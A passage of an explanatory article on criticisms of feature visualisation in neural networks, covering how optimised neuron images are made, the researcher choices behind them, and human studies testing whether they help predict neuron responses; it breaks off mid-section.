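# Criticisms of feature visualisation: human judgement, political bias and limited openness

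## What is feature visualisation, and how does a neuron get its label?

Feature visualisation is a technique for studying artificial neural networks, mostly networks that classify images. A researcher picks one small part of a network, usually a single neuron, and has a computer search for an image that makes that part respond as strongly as possible. The researcher then looks at the image, often next to photographs that also produce a strong response, and gives the neuron a short label such as "curve detector" or "dog head".

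The idea of feature visualisation comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the method, describes feature visualisation as the same search for "preferred stimuli", except that a computer can build the stimulus from scratch. Expectations of the method have grown. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), a later critique, collects them, from the 2009 hope that such pictures "can help understand" what a network has learned to the flat statement in 2018 that feature visualisation "helps us answer what the network detects".

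### Neurons, layers and activations

A small classifier might label a photograph as "cat", "car" or "banana". The photograph enters as a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour. These numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new set of numbers from the set before it, and the last layer gives a score for each of the three answers.

A neuron, or unit, is one of these computed values. In many image networks, it is a weighted sum of values from the previous layer, with any negative result replaced by zero. Its value for a given photograph is called its activation, and a higher activation means a stronger response. During training, a program runs the network on many photographs with known answers and gradually adjusts the weights until the scores are right. Nobody decides in advance what a neuron in the middle of the network should respond to, so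 it has no label at first.

Image networks usually apply the same weights at every position in the picture, so a detector for curved lines, for example, works in the top left corner as well as in the centre. The grid of results from one detector is a channel. A neuron is strictly a channel at one position, but researchers often call the whole channel a neuron. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* (2017) for whole channels. An address such as "mixed4a, unit 143" gives the layer and then the channel. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a blog post announcing the article of the same name, describes a progression from edges in early layers to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects.

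### Making the picture

The search for an image has a compact mathematical form:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here x is a candidate image, represented as a list of pixel values, and a(x) is the activation it produces in the chosen neuron. R(x) is the regulariser, a penalty that grows as the image becomes less smooth or less natural. It might add up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts against the activation. "Argmax" means the x for which the expression in brackets is largest, and x* is that image. Nguyen and colleagues write the formula without λ and balance the activation against the penalty through the size of the steps described below.

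The network's weights stay frozen throughout. Training changes the weights to suit the images, whereas feature visualisation changes an image to suit the weights. The computer starts from random noise, passes it through the network and reads off the activation. It then computes the gradient, which tells for every pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise the activation, and by how much. It does the same for the penalty, moves all the pixels a small step in the better direction and starts again:

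xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∂a/∂xₜ − ε₂ ∂R/∂xₜ

The subscript t is the round number, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the step sizes. The loop stops when the activation passes a chosen threshold or after a chosen number of rounds.

Researchers can constrain the search by altering the image in each round instead of adding a penalty to the formula. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 rounds for most of their images, and in each round they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. This favours patterns that still activate the neuron after small changes. Some constraint is necessary because an unconstrained search tends to produce fine-grained noise that activates the neuron but doesn't look like anything recognisable.

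A neuron with only two input pixels illustrates what the search finds. Its activation is max(0, w·x), where x is the pair of pixel values, the weights are w = (3, 4), and w·x is 3 times the first pixel plus 4 times the second. Without a limit on x there is no best image, because doubling both pixels doubles the activation. We therefore fix the length of x at 1, so the squares of the two pixel values add up to 1. The weighted sum then equals 5 cos θ, where 5 is the length of w and θ is the angle between x and w. This is largest when θ is zero, so the best image points in the same direction as w. That image is (0.6, 0.8), and its activation is 5.

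The loop approaches the maximum quickly. If it starts at (1, 0), where the activation is 3, and takes steps of size 0.1, rescaling the input to length 1 after each step, the activation rises to about 4.04, 4.56 and then 4.80. Starting at (−1, 0) fails because the weighted sum there is −3, so the activation is zero and small changes leave it at zero. The gradient is therefore zero and gives no direction to move in. Maximising the weighted sum before negative values are set to zero avoids this problem.

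Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, the report that introduced the method, noted that for any neuron in the first layer, the input of limited length that activates it most is proportional to its weights, so the picture simply displays the weights. This is no longer true deeper in the network, where the activation depends on the pixels through several layers of sums and cutoffs. The activation can then have many peaks, and the optimisation loop climbs whichever one is near its starting point.

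Even the two-pixel picture can lead to a bad label. Someone who saw the optimal picture, (0.6, 0.8), might write "brighter on the right". Yet the reversed picture, (0.8, 0.6), is brighter on the left and still produces an activation of 4.8, or 96 per cent of the maximum. "Both pixels bright" would be the better description, but the optimal picture alone is not enough to show that.

### From pictures to a word

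The obvious check is to look at real images. A researcher runs a large collection of photographs through the network and sorts them by how strongly they activate the neuron. The top photographs are the neuron's dataset examples, and Nguyen and colleagues say it is common to study the top nine.

Such examples have the advantage of being images the network might actually receive, but this also makes them ambiguous. If a picture of a bird on a branch activates a neuron, the neuron may be responding to the bird or to the branch. The top nine may also show only one of several kinds of image that activate the neuron. Erhan and colleagues asked in 2009 how many examples to keep for each neuron and how to work out what they have in common. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue that an optimised image helps because it separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies the cause. They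 also grant that photographs can show weak and moderate responses as well as the strongest, which the usual optimised image cannot.

Labellers go back and forth between optimised images and dataset examples. In the 2017 article, the optimised image for one neuron had eyes and downward curves, and a viewer could reasonably have called the neuron a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers checked further by generating several images at once, with an extra term in the formula that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one curved upwards. The researchers revised their reading to "mostly about the fur texture" and looked at the dataset examples, which broadly fit the new reading and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

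In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defended the label "curve detector" with seven kinds of evidence. Besides optimised images and photographs, they drew artificial curves at many angles, and they rotated photographs to see whether one neuron stopped responding as the next in the family became active. They read the weights that feed the neurons and examined which later neurons use the output. Finally, they set a replacement neuron's weights by hand and found that it behaved much like the original. They still accepted that the neurons might respond to some other, rarer stimulus. Most labels rest on much less evidence, and the same researchers regard an optimised image together with dataset examples as "already quite a strong argument".

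### How the method developed

Erhan and colleagues tried the search on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural photographs. They ran it from nine random starts for each neuron and kept the image that activated the neuron most. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them. Different starts no longer led to a single pattern when the patches were 20 by 20 pixels, and they suspected that the method had worked earlier because the data were simple.

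Larger images needed stronger constraints. In *Inceptionism*, three Google employees, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), started from noise and obtained recognisable bananas once they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as in photographs. Their pictures of dumbbells had muscular arms attached. They suggested that the training images might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it, so the pictures had exposed a flaw in what the network had learned. They also started from ordinary photographs and amplified whatever a layer responded to, and this variant became famous as DeepDream.

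Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's 2017 article turned these experiments into a general toolkit. Its appendix had pictures for every channel of GoogLeNet, an image classifier that later papers call InceptionV1. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) announced the release of the code as a library called Lucid.

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) introduced activation atlases in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They fed a million photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations of all the neurons in a layer at one random position in each photograph. They arranged these records on a flat map so that similar ones lay close together, divided the map into cells, and made one picture from the average of each cell. OpenAI, the AI company that worked with Google on the atlases, presented them as a move from individual neurons to the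 space that neurons jointly represent. The researchers labelled each cell by calculating which of the network's output classes it most supported. This means no person has to write the labels, but they can only come from the class list. For example, one cell that seemed to help the network recognise a diver's air tank pointed most strongly to "steam locomotive".

In 2020 OpenAI published pictures of the neurons in several well-known vision models online as *Microscope*, so that a researcher who called one neuron a car detector could link to it and let others look. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) argue in *VITAL* that current methods for making such pictures often produce unrecognisable images full of repeated patterns, and they propose a method that brings the images' statistics closer to those of real images.

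### Where someone has to choose

Between a trained network and a published label, people make at least five decisions.

- Which neuron to study. A modern network has thousands, and few get a close look. The choice extends to combinations of neurons: Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert printed pictures for random combinations and stated in the caption that they had hand-picked them for interpretability.
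- Which regulariser to use, and how strongly to weight it. Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization*, a critical essay, objects that researchers repeatedly adjust the technique until its images look intelligible to people.
- Which examples to look at: the top nine photographs, a larger set, or a sample that includes weak responses. The collection of photographs is itself a choice.
- Which word to write down, and how broad to make it. "Dog head", "fur" and "brown texture" can all fit the same few pictures.
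- Which results to publish. Carter and colleagues said openly that they had cherry-picked some of their comparisons for brevity, and they gave readers an interactive version with the rest.

Bias can enter this process at different points. Carter and colleagues noticed that the people in their atlas had a uniform skin colour, and suspected that the training photographs were the reason. If so, the bias is in the model, and an honest labeller ought to report it. A labeller who gives a loaded name to a neuron with an ordinary function adds their own bias. Someone who publishes only the most embarrassing neurons can mislead readers even if all the pictures and text are accurate.

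### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons have no good one-word label because they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example of such a "polysemantic" neuron is unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1. In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described it as responding to cats, foxes and cars. Three years later, in *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues listed cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. The later list drops foxes and adds cat legs, although two of the researchers worked on both articles.

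Olah and colleagues attribute neurons that respond to several unrelated things to "superposition". In one layer of InceptionV1, a neuron detects cars from windows above and wheels below. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. They argue that this lets the network handle more features than it has neurons, and that later layers can usually distinguish cars from dogs because the two rarely appear in the same photograph. Superposition also makes the network hard to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each represents 25 possible connections.

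Language models have the same difficulty. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites a 2020 study in which each neuron of a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns. Much research therefore moved from neurons to features, meaning directions in the space of a layer's activations. One tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. If the training works, cars and dogs end up in separate features even where they shared neurons before. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, used sparse autoencoders to split polysemantic neurons into a larger number of units. *What are polysemantic neurons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that these units are claimed to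 be more interpretable, not that they are. It also quotes Olah, by then at Anthropic, calling superposition "primarily an engineering problem".

A feature found in this way still arrives without a name. Someone, or some program, has to look at the images or passages of text that activate it and write a word, and someone picks which of the many features to present. The training of the autoencoder adds decisions too, such as how many features to allow. Cleaner units may make the labeller's task easier, but they leave the critics' three objections standing:

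- The pictures and the labels depend on human judgement, so a label may reflect what a researcher expected to see as much as what the neuron does.
- The politics of the labeller, or of the list from which the labels come, may colour the names, above all where a neuron responds to public figures or social groups.
- Outsiders often lack the weights, data, code or labels that they would need to check a published claim for themselves.

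## How much of the picture depends on the researcher's choices?

Human judgement affects the picture before anyone tries to interpret it. In the formula for the optimised image, only the activation a(x) comes from the network. The researcher chooses the regulariser R(x), its weight λ and any shifting or rotating of the image between steps. Different settings can produce very different pictures for the same neuron.

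### Why an unconstrained search ends in noise

An unconstrained search produces high-frequency noise, in which brightness and colour change sharply from one pixel to the next. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reported in *Feature Visualization* that carefully tuning the step size did not remove this noise. In a long enough search, some of what the neuron detects in photographs also appeared, but the noise still dominated the image.

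One likely cause is the way image networks shrink a picture as it passes through the layers. Many layers move a filter two pixels at a time instead of one, which engineers call a strided convolution. A filter three pixels wide would cover pixels 1 to 3 of a row, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so it would cover pixels 3 and 5 twice but pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once. When the computer works back from the activation to the pixels, those covered twice tend to get a larger gradient. The search then changes them faster, and a regular grid builds up. The three researchers thought that strided convolutions and pooling, a similar shrinking operation, were an important part of the cause, but said they did not fully understand it.

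They also saw a close link to adversarial examples, which are images that make a network respond strongly, or wrongly, for reasons a person cannot see. The search does not exclude such images, because the activation does not depend on whether the image could be a real photograph.

### What the regulariser changes

An invented example with three candidate images shows how a regulariser removes the noise. A patch of noise has an activation of 12 and a roughness of 10, a dog-like image has 9 and 2, and a plain brown blur has 5 and 0. The search picks the image with the highest value of activation minus λ times roughness.

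| λ | Noise | Dog-like image | Brown blur | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 9 | 5 | Noise |
| 0.25 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5 | Noise |
| 0.375 | 8.25 | 8.25 | 5 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 7 | 8 | 5 | Dog-like image |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 5 | Dog-like image |
| 3 | −18 | 3 | 5 | Brown blur |

The noise and the dog-like image score equally when 12 − 10λ = 9 − 2λ, which gives λ = 0.375. Above that value the dog-like image scores highest, until λ passes 2 and the blur does. The neuron's response to each image is the same in every row, so the researcher cannot determine which λ is correct by measuring the neuron. Someone who wants a recognisable picture will naturally choose a value between 0.375 and 2.

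Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, put this in statistical terms. Maximising a(x) − λR(x) gives the same image as finding the most probable one under a distribution proportional to

exp(a(x)) × exp(−λR(x)).

The second factor is a prior, an assumption about how plausible each image is, made without reference to the neuron's activation. With λ = 0.5 in the example, the prior makes the dog-like image about 55 times as plausible as the noise (e⁴). The activation favours the noise by a factor of about 20 (e³), so the prior outweighs it. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the finished picture reflects both the meaning of the feature and the kinds of images the regulariser favours.

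Each kind of constraint has a drawback. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurring the image after each step, suppresses real edges along with the noise. A learned prior, which is a second network trained on photographs to model what images look like, gives the most realistic results but makes it hard to tell which parts of the picture came from the network under study, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledged.

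Some choices affect the picture without appearing in the formula. The same researchers adjusted the strength of wave patterns across the whole image instead of single pixels. In principle this changes only the route of the search and not the location of the peaks, but the route can decide which peak the search reaches. The researchers could not tell whether they had only sped up the search or had also regularised it.

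Settings also do not carry over reliably from one kind of model to another. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) adapts the method to image generators and tests the usual regularisers one by one. Their effects depended on whether the researchers had first separated the model's activations into cleaner features.

A single best image can mislead even when the regulariser is harmless. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, repeat an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár about a neuron that responds to random static. Each pixel in static varies around mid-grey, which is its most probable value. The most probable image is therefore a plain grey square, although real static almost never looks like one. A search for the optimal input may return the grey square, and a labeller who saw only that would have no reason to think of static.

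### Steering the picture towards a theme

Researchers deliberately influence the picture in faceted feature visualisation. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for CLIP, OpenAI's family of models that match images with text. It is designed for neurons that respond to several different kinds of image. A neuron for grocery stores, for example, may respond to both the outside and the inside of a shop. Ordinary feature visualisation either blends the two into a confusing picture or shows only one.

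The researcher first picks a theme, such as faces, text, logos or architecture, and collects images of it. For faces, Goh and colleagues used two existing collections of face photographs. The researcher then trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that adds up weighted activations from an earlier layer, to tell the theme images from ordinary photographs. Finally, the search looks for the image x that maximises

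f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x))).

Here g turns the image into activations in the earlier layer, and f turns those activations into the activation of the chosen neuron, so the first term is the ordinary objective. In the second term, w holds the probe's weights, and the gradient ∇f gives the effect on the neuron of a small change in each earlier activation. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and wᵀ means then summing the results, weighted by w.

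To see what the second term does, suppose the simple case where f is a weighted sum of the earlier activations, with weights v₁, v₂ and so on. The gradient then consists of those weights, and the whole objective becomes the sum of (1 + wᵢ)vᵢgᵢ over all the earlier activations. Steering therefore multiplies each of the neuron's own weights by 1 + wᵢ.

A neuron might have a weight of 0.3 on a brick detector and 0.1 on an eye detector, so it responds three times as strongly to bricks as to eyes. If a face probe gives bricks a weight of 0 and eyes a weight of 3, the objective rewards bricks by 0.3 and eyes by 0.4, and the picture favours eyes. If the neuron's weight on eyes were zero, the objective would not reward eyes at all, and steering could not put them in the picture. A simpler objective that just added the probe's score, f(g(x)) + wᵀg(x), would reward eyes even then. Goh and colleagues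 tried that version and found its pictures much worse. They believe the gradient in the full objective filters out activations that do not contribute to the neuron.

A face in a faceted picture is therefore some evidence that face-like patterns raise the neuron's activation, but not that the neuron responds mainly to faces, because the researcher asked for a face. The inference is weaker in real networks than in the example, because they are not simple weighted sums and the gradient changes during the search. The likeness of a particular person is more informative. The probe has learned to separate faces in general from other images, which doesn't favour any individual, so the likeness probably comes from the network. This matters for the CLIP neurons that respond to politicians.

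For their overview of CLIP neurons, the researchers showed either the ordinary or the faceted picture of each neuron, whichever illustrated it better. They chose the labels only after looking at hundreds of images that activated each neuron, so the faceted picture was not their only evidence.

### Exploring a hypothesis and testing it

The essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems compares researchers who repeatedly adjust their visualisation methods to a psychologist who tries several statistical analyses and reports the one with a significant result. The network corresponds to the data, the visualisation procedure to the analysis, and the researcher's sense that a picture is intelligible to the threshold for significance. If researchers choose a procedure because it gives intelligible pictures, those pictures cannot show that neurons respond to intelligible things.

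The essay does not accuse anyone of hiding this, since *Feature Visualization* states that useful pictures require a constraint. The essay also defends exploration as a necessary first step, provided that researchers say that is what they are doing. For a test, they would have to fix the procedure in advance, and the essay finds no established practice of doing so in the field.

Leavitt and Morcos, who worked at Facebook AI Research, warn more broadly that looking at pictures can work like a Rorschach test and reinforce what the researcher already believes. They cite saliency maps, a related technique meant to highlight the parts of a photograph that mattered to a network's decision. Many of these maps hardly changed when researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones. The maps had looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects, which people notice anyway.

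Their remedy is to make claims that an experiment could refute, and they show how to strengthen one step by step:

- "Neurons that respond to specific features are the foundation of how networks function" cannot fail, because nobody has said what "foundation" means.
- "If such neurons are important, we should find some" can fail, but finding them says little about what they do.
- "If they are necessary, removing them should lower accuracy" predicts the result of an intervention.
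- The strong version predicts that removing curve-selective neurons will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also sets up a rival prediction, that removing a curve direction spread across many neurons will do more damage.

An optimised picture shows only that some image activates the neuron strongly. In earlier experiments, the same researchers trained networks under a penalty that made individual neurons less selective for particular classes. They found that performance did not depend much on this selectivity and sometimes improved without it. An accurate label for a neuron therefore doesn't show that the network needs the neuron.

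Some work already meets a higher standard. The evidence for curve detectors in *Zoom In* included setting a neuron's weights by hand, a test that could have failed. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that intervention-based research now more often states weakly to moderately falsifiable hypotheses. It adds that a claim good enough for debugging would need a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for failure, which are hard to provide with current methods.

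### Perceptual bias

Offert and Bell, who approach machine vision from the study of images, argue that the problem is more fundamental than research habits. They use the term "perceptual bias" for the gap between how we expect a vision system to represent the world and how it actually does. Perceptual bias differs from bias in the training photographs, and making those photographs more diverse would not remove it.

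Offert and Bell find that networks differ from human perception at two levels. Networks rely heavily on fine texture, which is why unconstrained pictures look like noise to people. Regularisers hide this difference. Networks also spread an object over many neurons and reuse those neurons for other objects, whereas people see an object as one connected thing. Learned priors hide this second difference. Offert and Bell conclude that the more legible a picture is, the less it represents the network, and that we should treat legible pictures as illustrations rather than traces of what the network perceives.

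*Feature Visualization* defends constraining pictures towards natural images by arguing that the noise activates neurons in ways that "don't occur in real life". If so, the constraint removes something irrelevant and keeps the picture close to the inputs the network will receive. Explainable Intelligent Systems replies that nobody has proved this. Real photographs might contain faint high-frequency patterns that help the network classify them, and a picture without those patterns would leave out part of what the network uses.

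Both sides have a point, but Offert and Bell state their trade-off more strongly than their evidence allows, because they describe legibility and representation as inversely proportional without measuring either. In the invented example above, the dog-like image still produces an activation of 9, three-quarters of what the noise produces, so it is a real stimulus for the neuron. Researchers could report next to each picture how much activation they gave up for legibility.

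Offert and Bell also visualised output classes of InceptionV3, a later relative of InceptionV1, and selected some surprising results by hand. The picture for "fence" appeared to contain people confined behind fences. They checked the 1,300 training photographs for that class and found a few such scenes, so the picture had exposed a bias in the training data. The picture for "sunglass" contained reflected landscapes, which they took for deserts. The training photographs included many close-ups of sunglasses with reflections, but the desert turned out to be their own interpretation. Having the training photographs allowed them to distinguish what came from the data from what they had read into the pictures.

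### Choosing which pictures to show

A reader who sees ten pictures in an article needs to know how many the researchers looked at. To take invented figures, if one in fifty meaningless pictures happened to look like something recognisable, a layer of 500 channels would produce ten such pictures by chance. A reader can therefore learn little about a whole network from a handful of clear examples.

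Stephen Casper, who often works with feature visualisations, compared the cover images of the 2017 article with pictures from a deep layer of another network, Inception-v4, in OpenAI's *Microscope*. The Inception-v4 pictures were much harder to describe and, in his experience, more typical. He accepts that a paper may open with its best examples and admits to doing this himself. He objects to arguments that rest on a series of selected examples without accounting for how many neurons and explanations the researchers could have tried. He adds that a field which judges methods by their best pictures will develop methods that do well in the best case but not in the average case.

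His comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the two sets of pictures come from different networks and Inception-v4 may be harder to visualise. But the risk he describes is real. The 2017 article's full catalogue of GoogLeNet channels offers some protection, because a sceptical reader can judge a random sample of its pictures. Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 CLIP neurons and classed 76 per cent as interpretable, although the people who judged them had also developed the method.

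Publishing pictures of every neuron limits researchers' choice of which neurons to show, but they may still have tuned the procedure that produced all the pictures to make them legible.

### Methods with less hand-tuning

Much recent work still sets the penalties by hand. *SALVE* (2025), a method for editing networks through sparse autoencoder features, penalises large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels, each with its own weight, and also applies random transformations.

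MACO goes further in removing these settings, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents it as a way to rely on minimal priors. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength and a position. MACO fixes the strengths at those of a typical photograph and changes only the positions, so fine noise cannot grow beyond its usual share. This replaces a hand-set penalty with the assumption that every feature suits the average photograph's mix of coarse and fine detail. The results can be poor. When Görgün and colleagues used MACO to picture the classes of a ResNet50 classifier and gave the pictures back to that classifier, it assigned only about 29 per cent to the right class.

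Their own method, VITAL, scored 99.9 per cent on the same test. It matches the distribution of activations that real reference images produce in several layers, rather than maximising the activation. For a neuron inside the network, the references are the image patches that activate it most. These patches share a weakness with dataset examples, because they can include things that don't activate the neuron, such as grass behind every bird whose beak does. VITAL therefore weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the neuron. A researcher still has to choose the reference images, the layers to match and the weights of two remaining penalties.

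Other methods let an image generator determine how the picture looks. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes the generator Stable Diffusion produce an image with a high activation. Zhou and colleagues object that this limits the search to what words can describe, and many features are hard to put into words. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) combines two generative models and alters the compressed code of an image directly, so it does not need a separate search for every picture.

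Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps, and they push each step towards a higher activation. The researcher still chooses how strong the push is. To compare methods fairly, they tuned each one to reach roughly the activation of the four strongest dataset examples. Four people and two language models then rated pictures of 100 features on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made each picture. The people's average rating for clarity was 2.92 for the new method and 1.92 for MACO. The features have no known correct labels, so the ratings measure how clearly the pictures convey a meaning, not whether that meaning is correct.

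With these methods, the researcher chooses a generator instead of tuning a smoothness penalty, and that choice also determines which photographs the generator learned from. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may still miss evidence that looks unnatural but affects the model's output. If a network relied on fine patterns that people cannot see, such a method could still produce natural-looking pictures.

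## Do the pictures tell people how a neuron responds to real images?

If a neuron detects dog fur, new photographs of dog fur should activate it and photographs of bicycles should not. Researchers can test whether the pictures help people make such predictions without first agreeing on the right label. They show people the optimised images for a neuron and ask them to predict which of two new photographs activates it more. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) argues that it is more practical to measure interpretability through people's judgements than to define it, because philosophers have long failed to find necessary and sufficient conditions for many everyday categories.

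### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran what they believe was the first such test on neurons in the middle layers of a network. They used InceptionV1 and made their optimised images with the 2017 method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. In the main version of the task, a participant saw nine reference images that activated a neuron strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The participant also saw two new photographs, one from each end of the neuron's range, and had to pick the one that activated it strongly. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

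Ten people took part in the first experiment. They were right on 82 per cent of trials with optimised reference images, 92 per cent with photographs as reference images, and close to chance with no reference images. The researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that they helped more than the optimised images. On the trials they got right, participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and more often very confident.

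A second experiment with 23 people repeated the comparison. Accuracy was almost unchanged with photographs, at 91 per cent, but was only 72 per cent with optimised images. The often-quoted 82 per cent is therefore better read as the upper end of a range. People who already knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. When participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weak ones, they scored 73 per cent with a photograph and about 65 per cent with an optimised image.

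The test arguably favours photographs, because participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how a network treats natural images, so a test should use them. This is a good reply for labels, since a label such as "dog fur" is mostly a claim about photographs. The researchers also took the two new photographs from opposite extremes to get the best possible performance, so their results are closer to an upper bound than to everyday use.

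The experiment also bears on the worry that articles show only the best pictures. Participants did slightly better on neurons the 2017 article had singled out as interpretable than on randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is some reassurance about the 2017 selection, although an experiment with ten participants could easily have missed a moderate difference.

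Participants sometimes answered correctly without understanding the neuron. They disagreed widely about how intuitive the optimised images were, and a few found them exhausting. Four said it was better to trust their first instinct. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the correct photograph, and could not explain how they had done so.

### Which part of the photograph matters?

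Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had defended optimised images by arguing that they isolate the cause of an activation. Asking people to choose between two whole photographs does not directly test whether they do.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim. They took a photograph that activated a neuron strongly and made two copies, each with a square patch of uniform colour. One patch was placed where it lowered the activation most, and the other where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the neuron more. For example, someone who knew that a neuron responded to dogs' eyes would reject the copy with the eyes covered. Guessing would again be right 50 per cent of the time.

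The participants were 323 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and the study's two lead authors, who served as experts. Each of five conditions had fifty online participants, and the conditions differed only in the reference images.

| Reference images | Online participants | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nine optimised images | 67% | 69% |
| Nine photographs | 67% | 73% |
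| Five photographs and four optimised images | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The abstract gives 68 per cent for optimised images instead of 67. Either figure is only slightly better than the 60 per cent people reached without reference images. They did that well because the test photographs contain clues of their own. Always picking the copy with the main object less covered would have scored 63 per cent, as would always picking the copy whose patch hid the more uniform area. Optimised images and ordinary photographs each raised the unaided score by about 7 of a possible 40 percentage points.

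In the mixed condition, replacing four of the nine photographs with optimised images brought no benefit. This result matters because researchers usually defend optimised images as a supplement to photographs.

Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how often two people made the same choices, using Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 for agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.33 between people who saw photographs, 0.28 between people who saw no reference images and 0.14 between people who saw optimised images. The optimised images seem to have led different viewers to different conclusions, which supports the complaint that how people interpret them depends on the person.

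Every patch in the task had the same size and shape, so it could not always cover exactly the part that mattered, and participants did better when the two patches differed more in their effect. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced MACO, later used the same design with 19 classes in three networks, but took all its neurons from the output layer. These neurons stand for named classes, so a participant who recognises the object in the picture already knows a great deal. *Sparks of Explainability* explains that this version also had a control group without pictures, but good performance would still not show that people can interpret the unnamed neurons in the middle of a network.

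### Larger networks and harder choices

These first experiments used a single network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Larger networks could plausibly be easier to interpret, because when a network has more neurons, fewer of them need to have several meanings. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 neurons, again choosing between two photographs, with chance at 50 per cent.

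With photographs as reference images, people's accuracy was around 80 per cent for all nine networks, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Optimised images helped people less than photographs did in every network for which the researchers tested both. They also helped less in networks that classified images more accurately.

Part of that decline may come from the method rather than the networks. Researchers had mostly tuned the search settings on GoogLeNet, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel could readjust only the most important ones for each network. They made no optimised images for vision transformers, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches, because they thought one step of the published procedure was hard to justify. Optimised images were clearly more useful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary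 ResNet-50. This fits the view that adversarial noise spoils many optimised images, but photographs were still far more helpful for the resistant network.

The most damaging result came from a small change in the task. For two networks, the researchers kept the same reference images but stopped taking the new photographs from the very ends of a neuron's activation range. They first moved to the 99th percentile, so the strong photograph still activated the neuron more than 99 in 100 others did. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs, and fell close to chance when they were optimised images. Activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate group of images at the top, so the researchers saw no reason to think that the neuron was suddenly responding to something else.

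A label such as "fur detector" normally implies that a neuron responds to ordinary photographs of fur as well as to a handful of extreme images. On this evidence, optimised images do little to help people predict how a neuron responds to ordinary photographs, and extreme photographs help less than the easy version of the task suggested.

Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2023) used a matching task with five sets of strongly activating natural images. Klein and Brendel say the task was meant to find an upper bound on what optimised images can convey about a neuron. The paper's title gives its conclusion: *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*.

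Wieland Brendel is an author of all four studies, so they are not independent of one another. However, the group has publicly released much of the code and data from its experiments, including the 130,000 answers.

### Right answers by elimination

A different group found a flaw in the task of choosing between two photographs. Participants usually saw weakly activating images as well as strongly activating ones. If the weakly activating images show corn and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, the other photograph is probably the answer. A participant can work this out without knowing what the neuron responds to.

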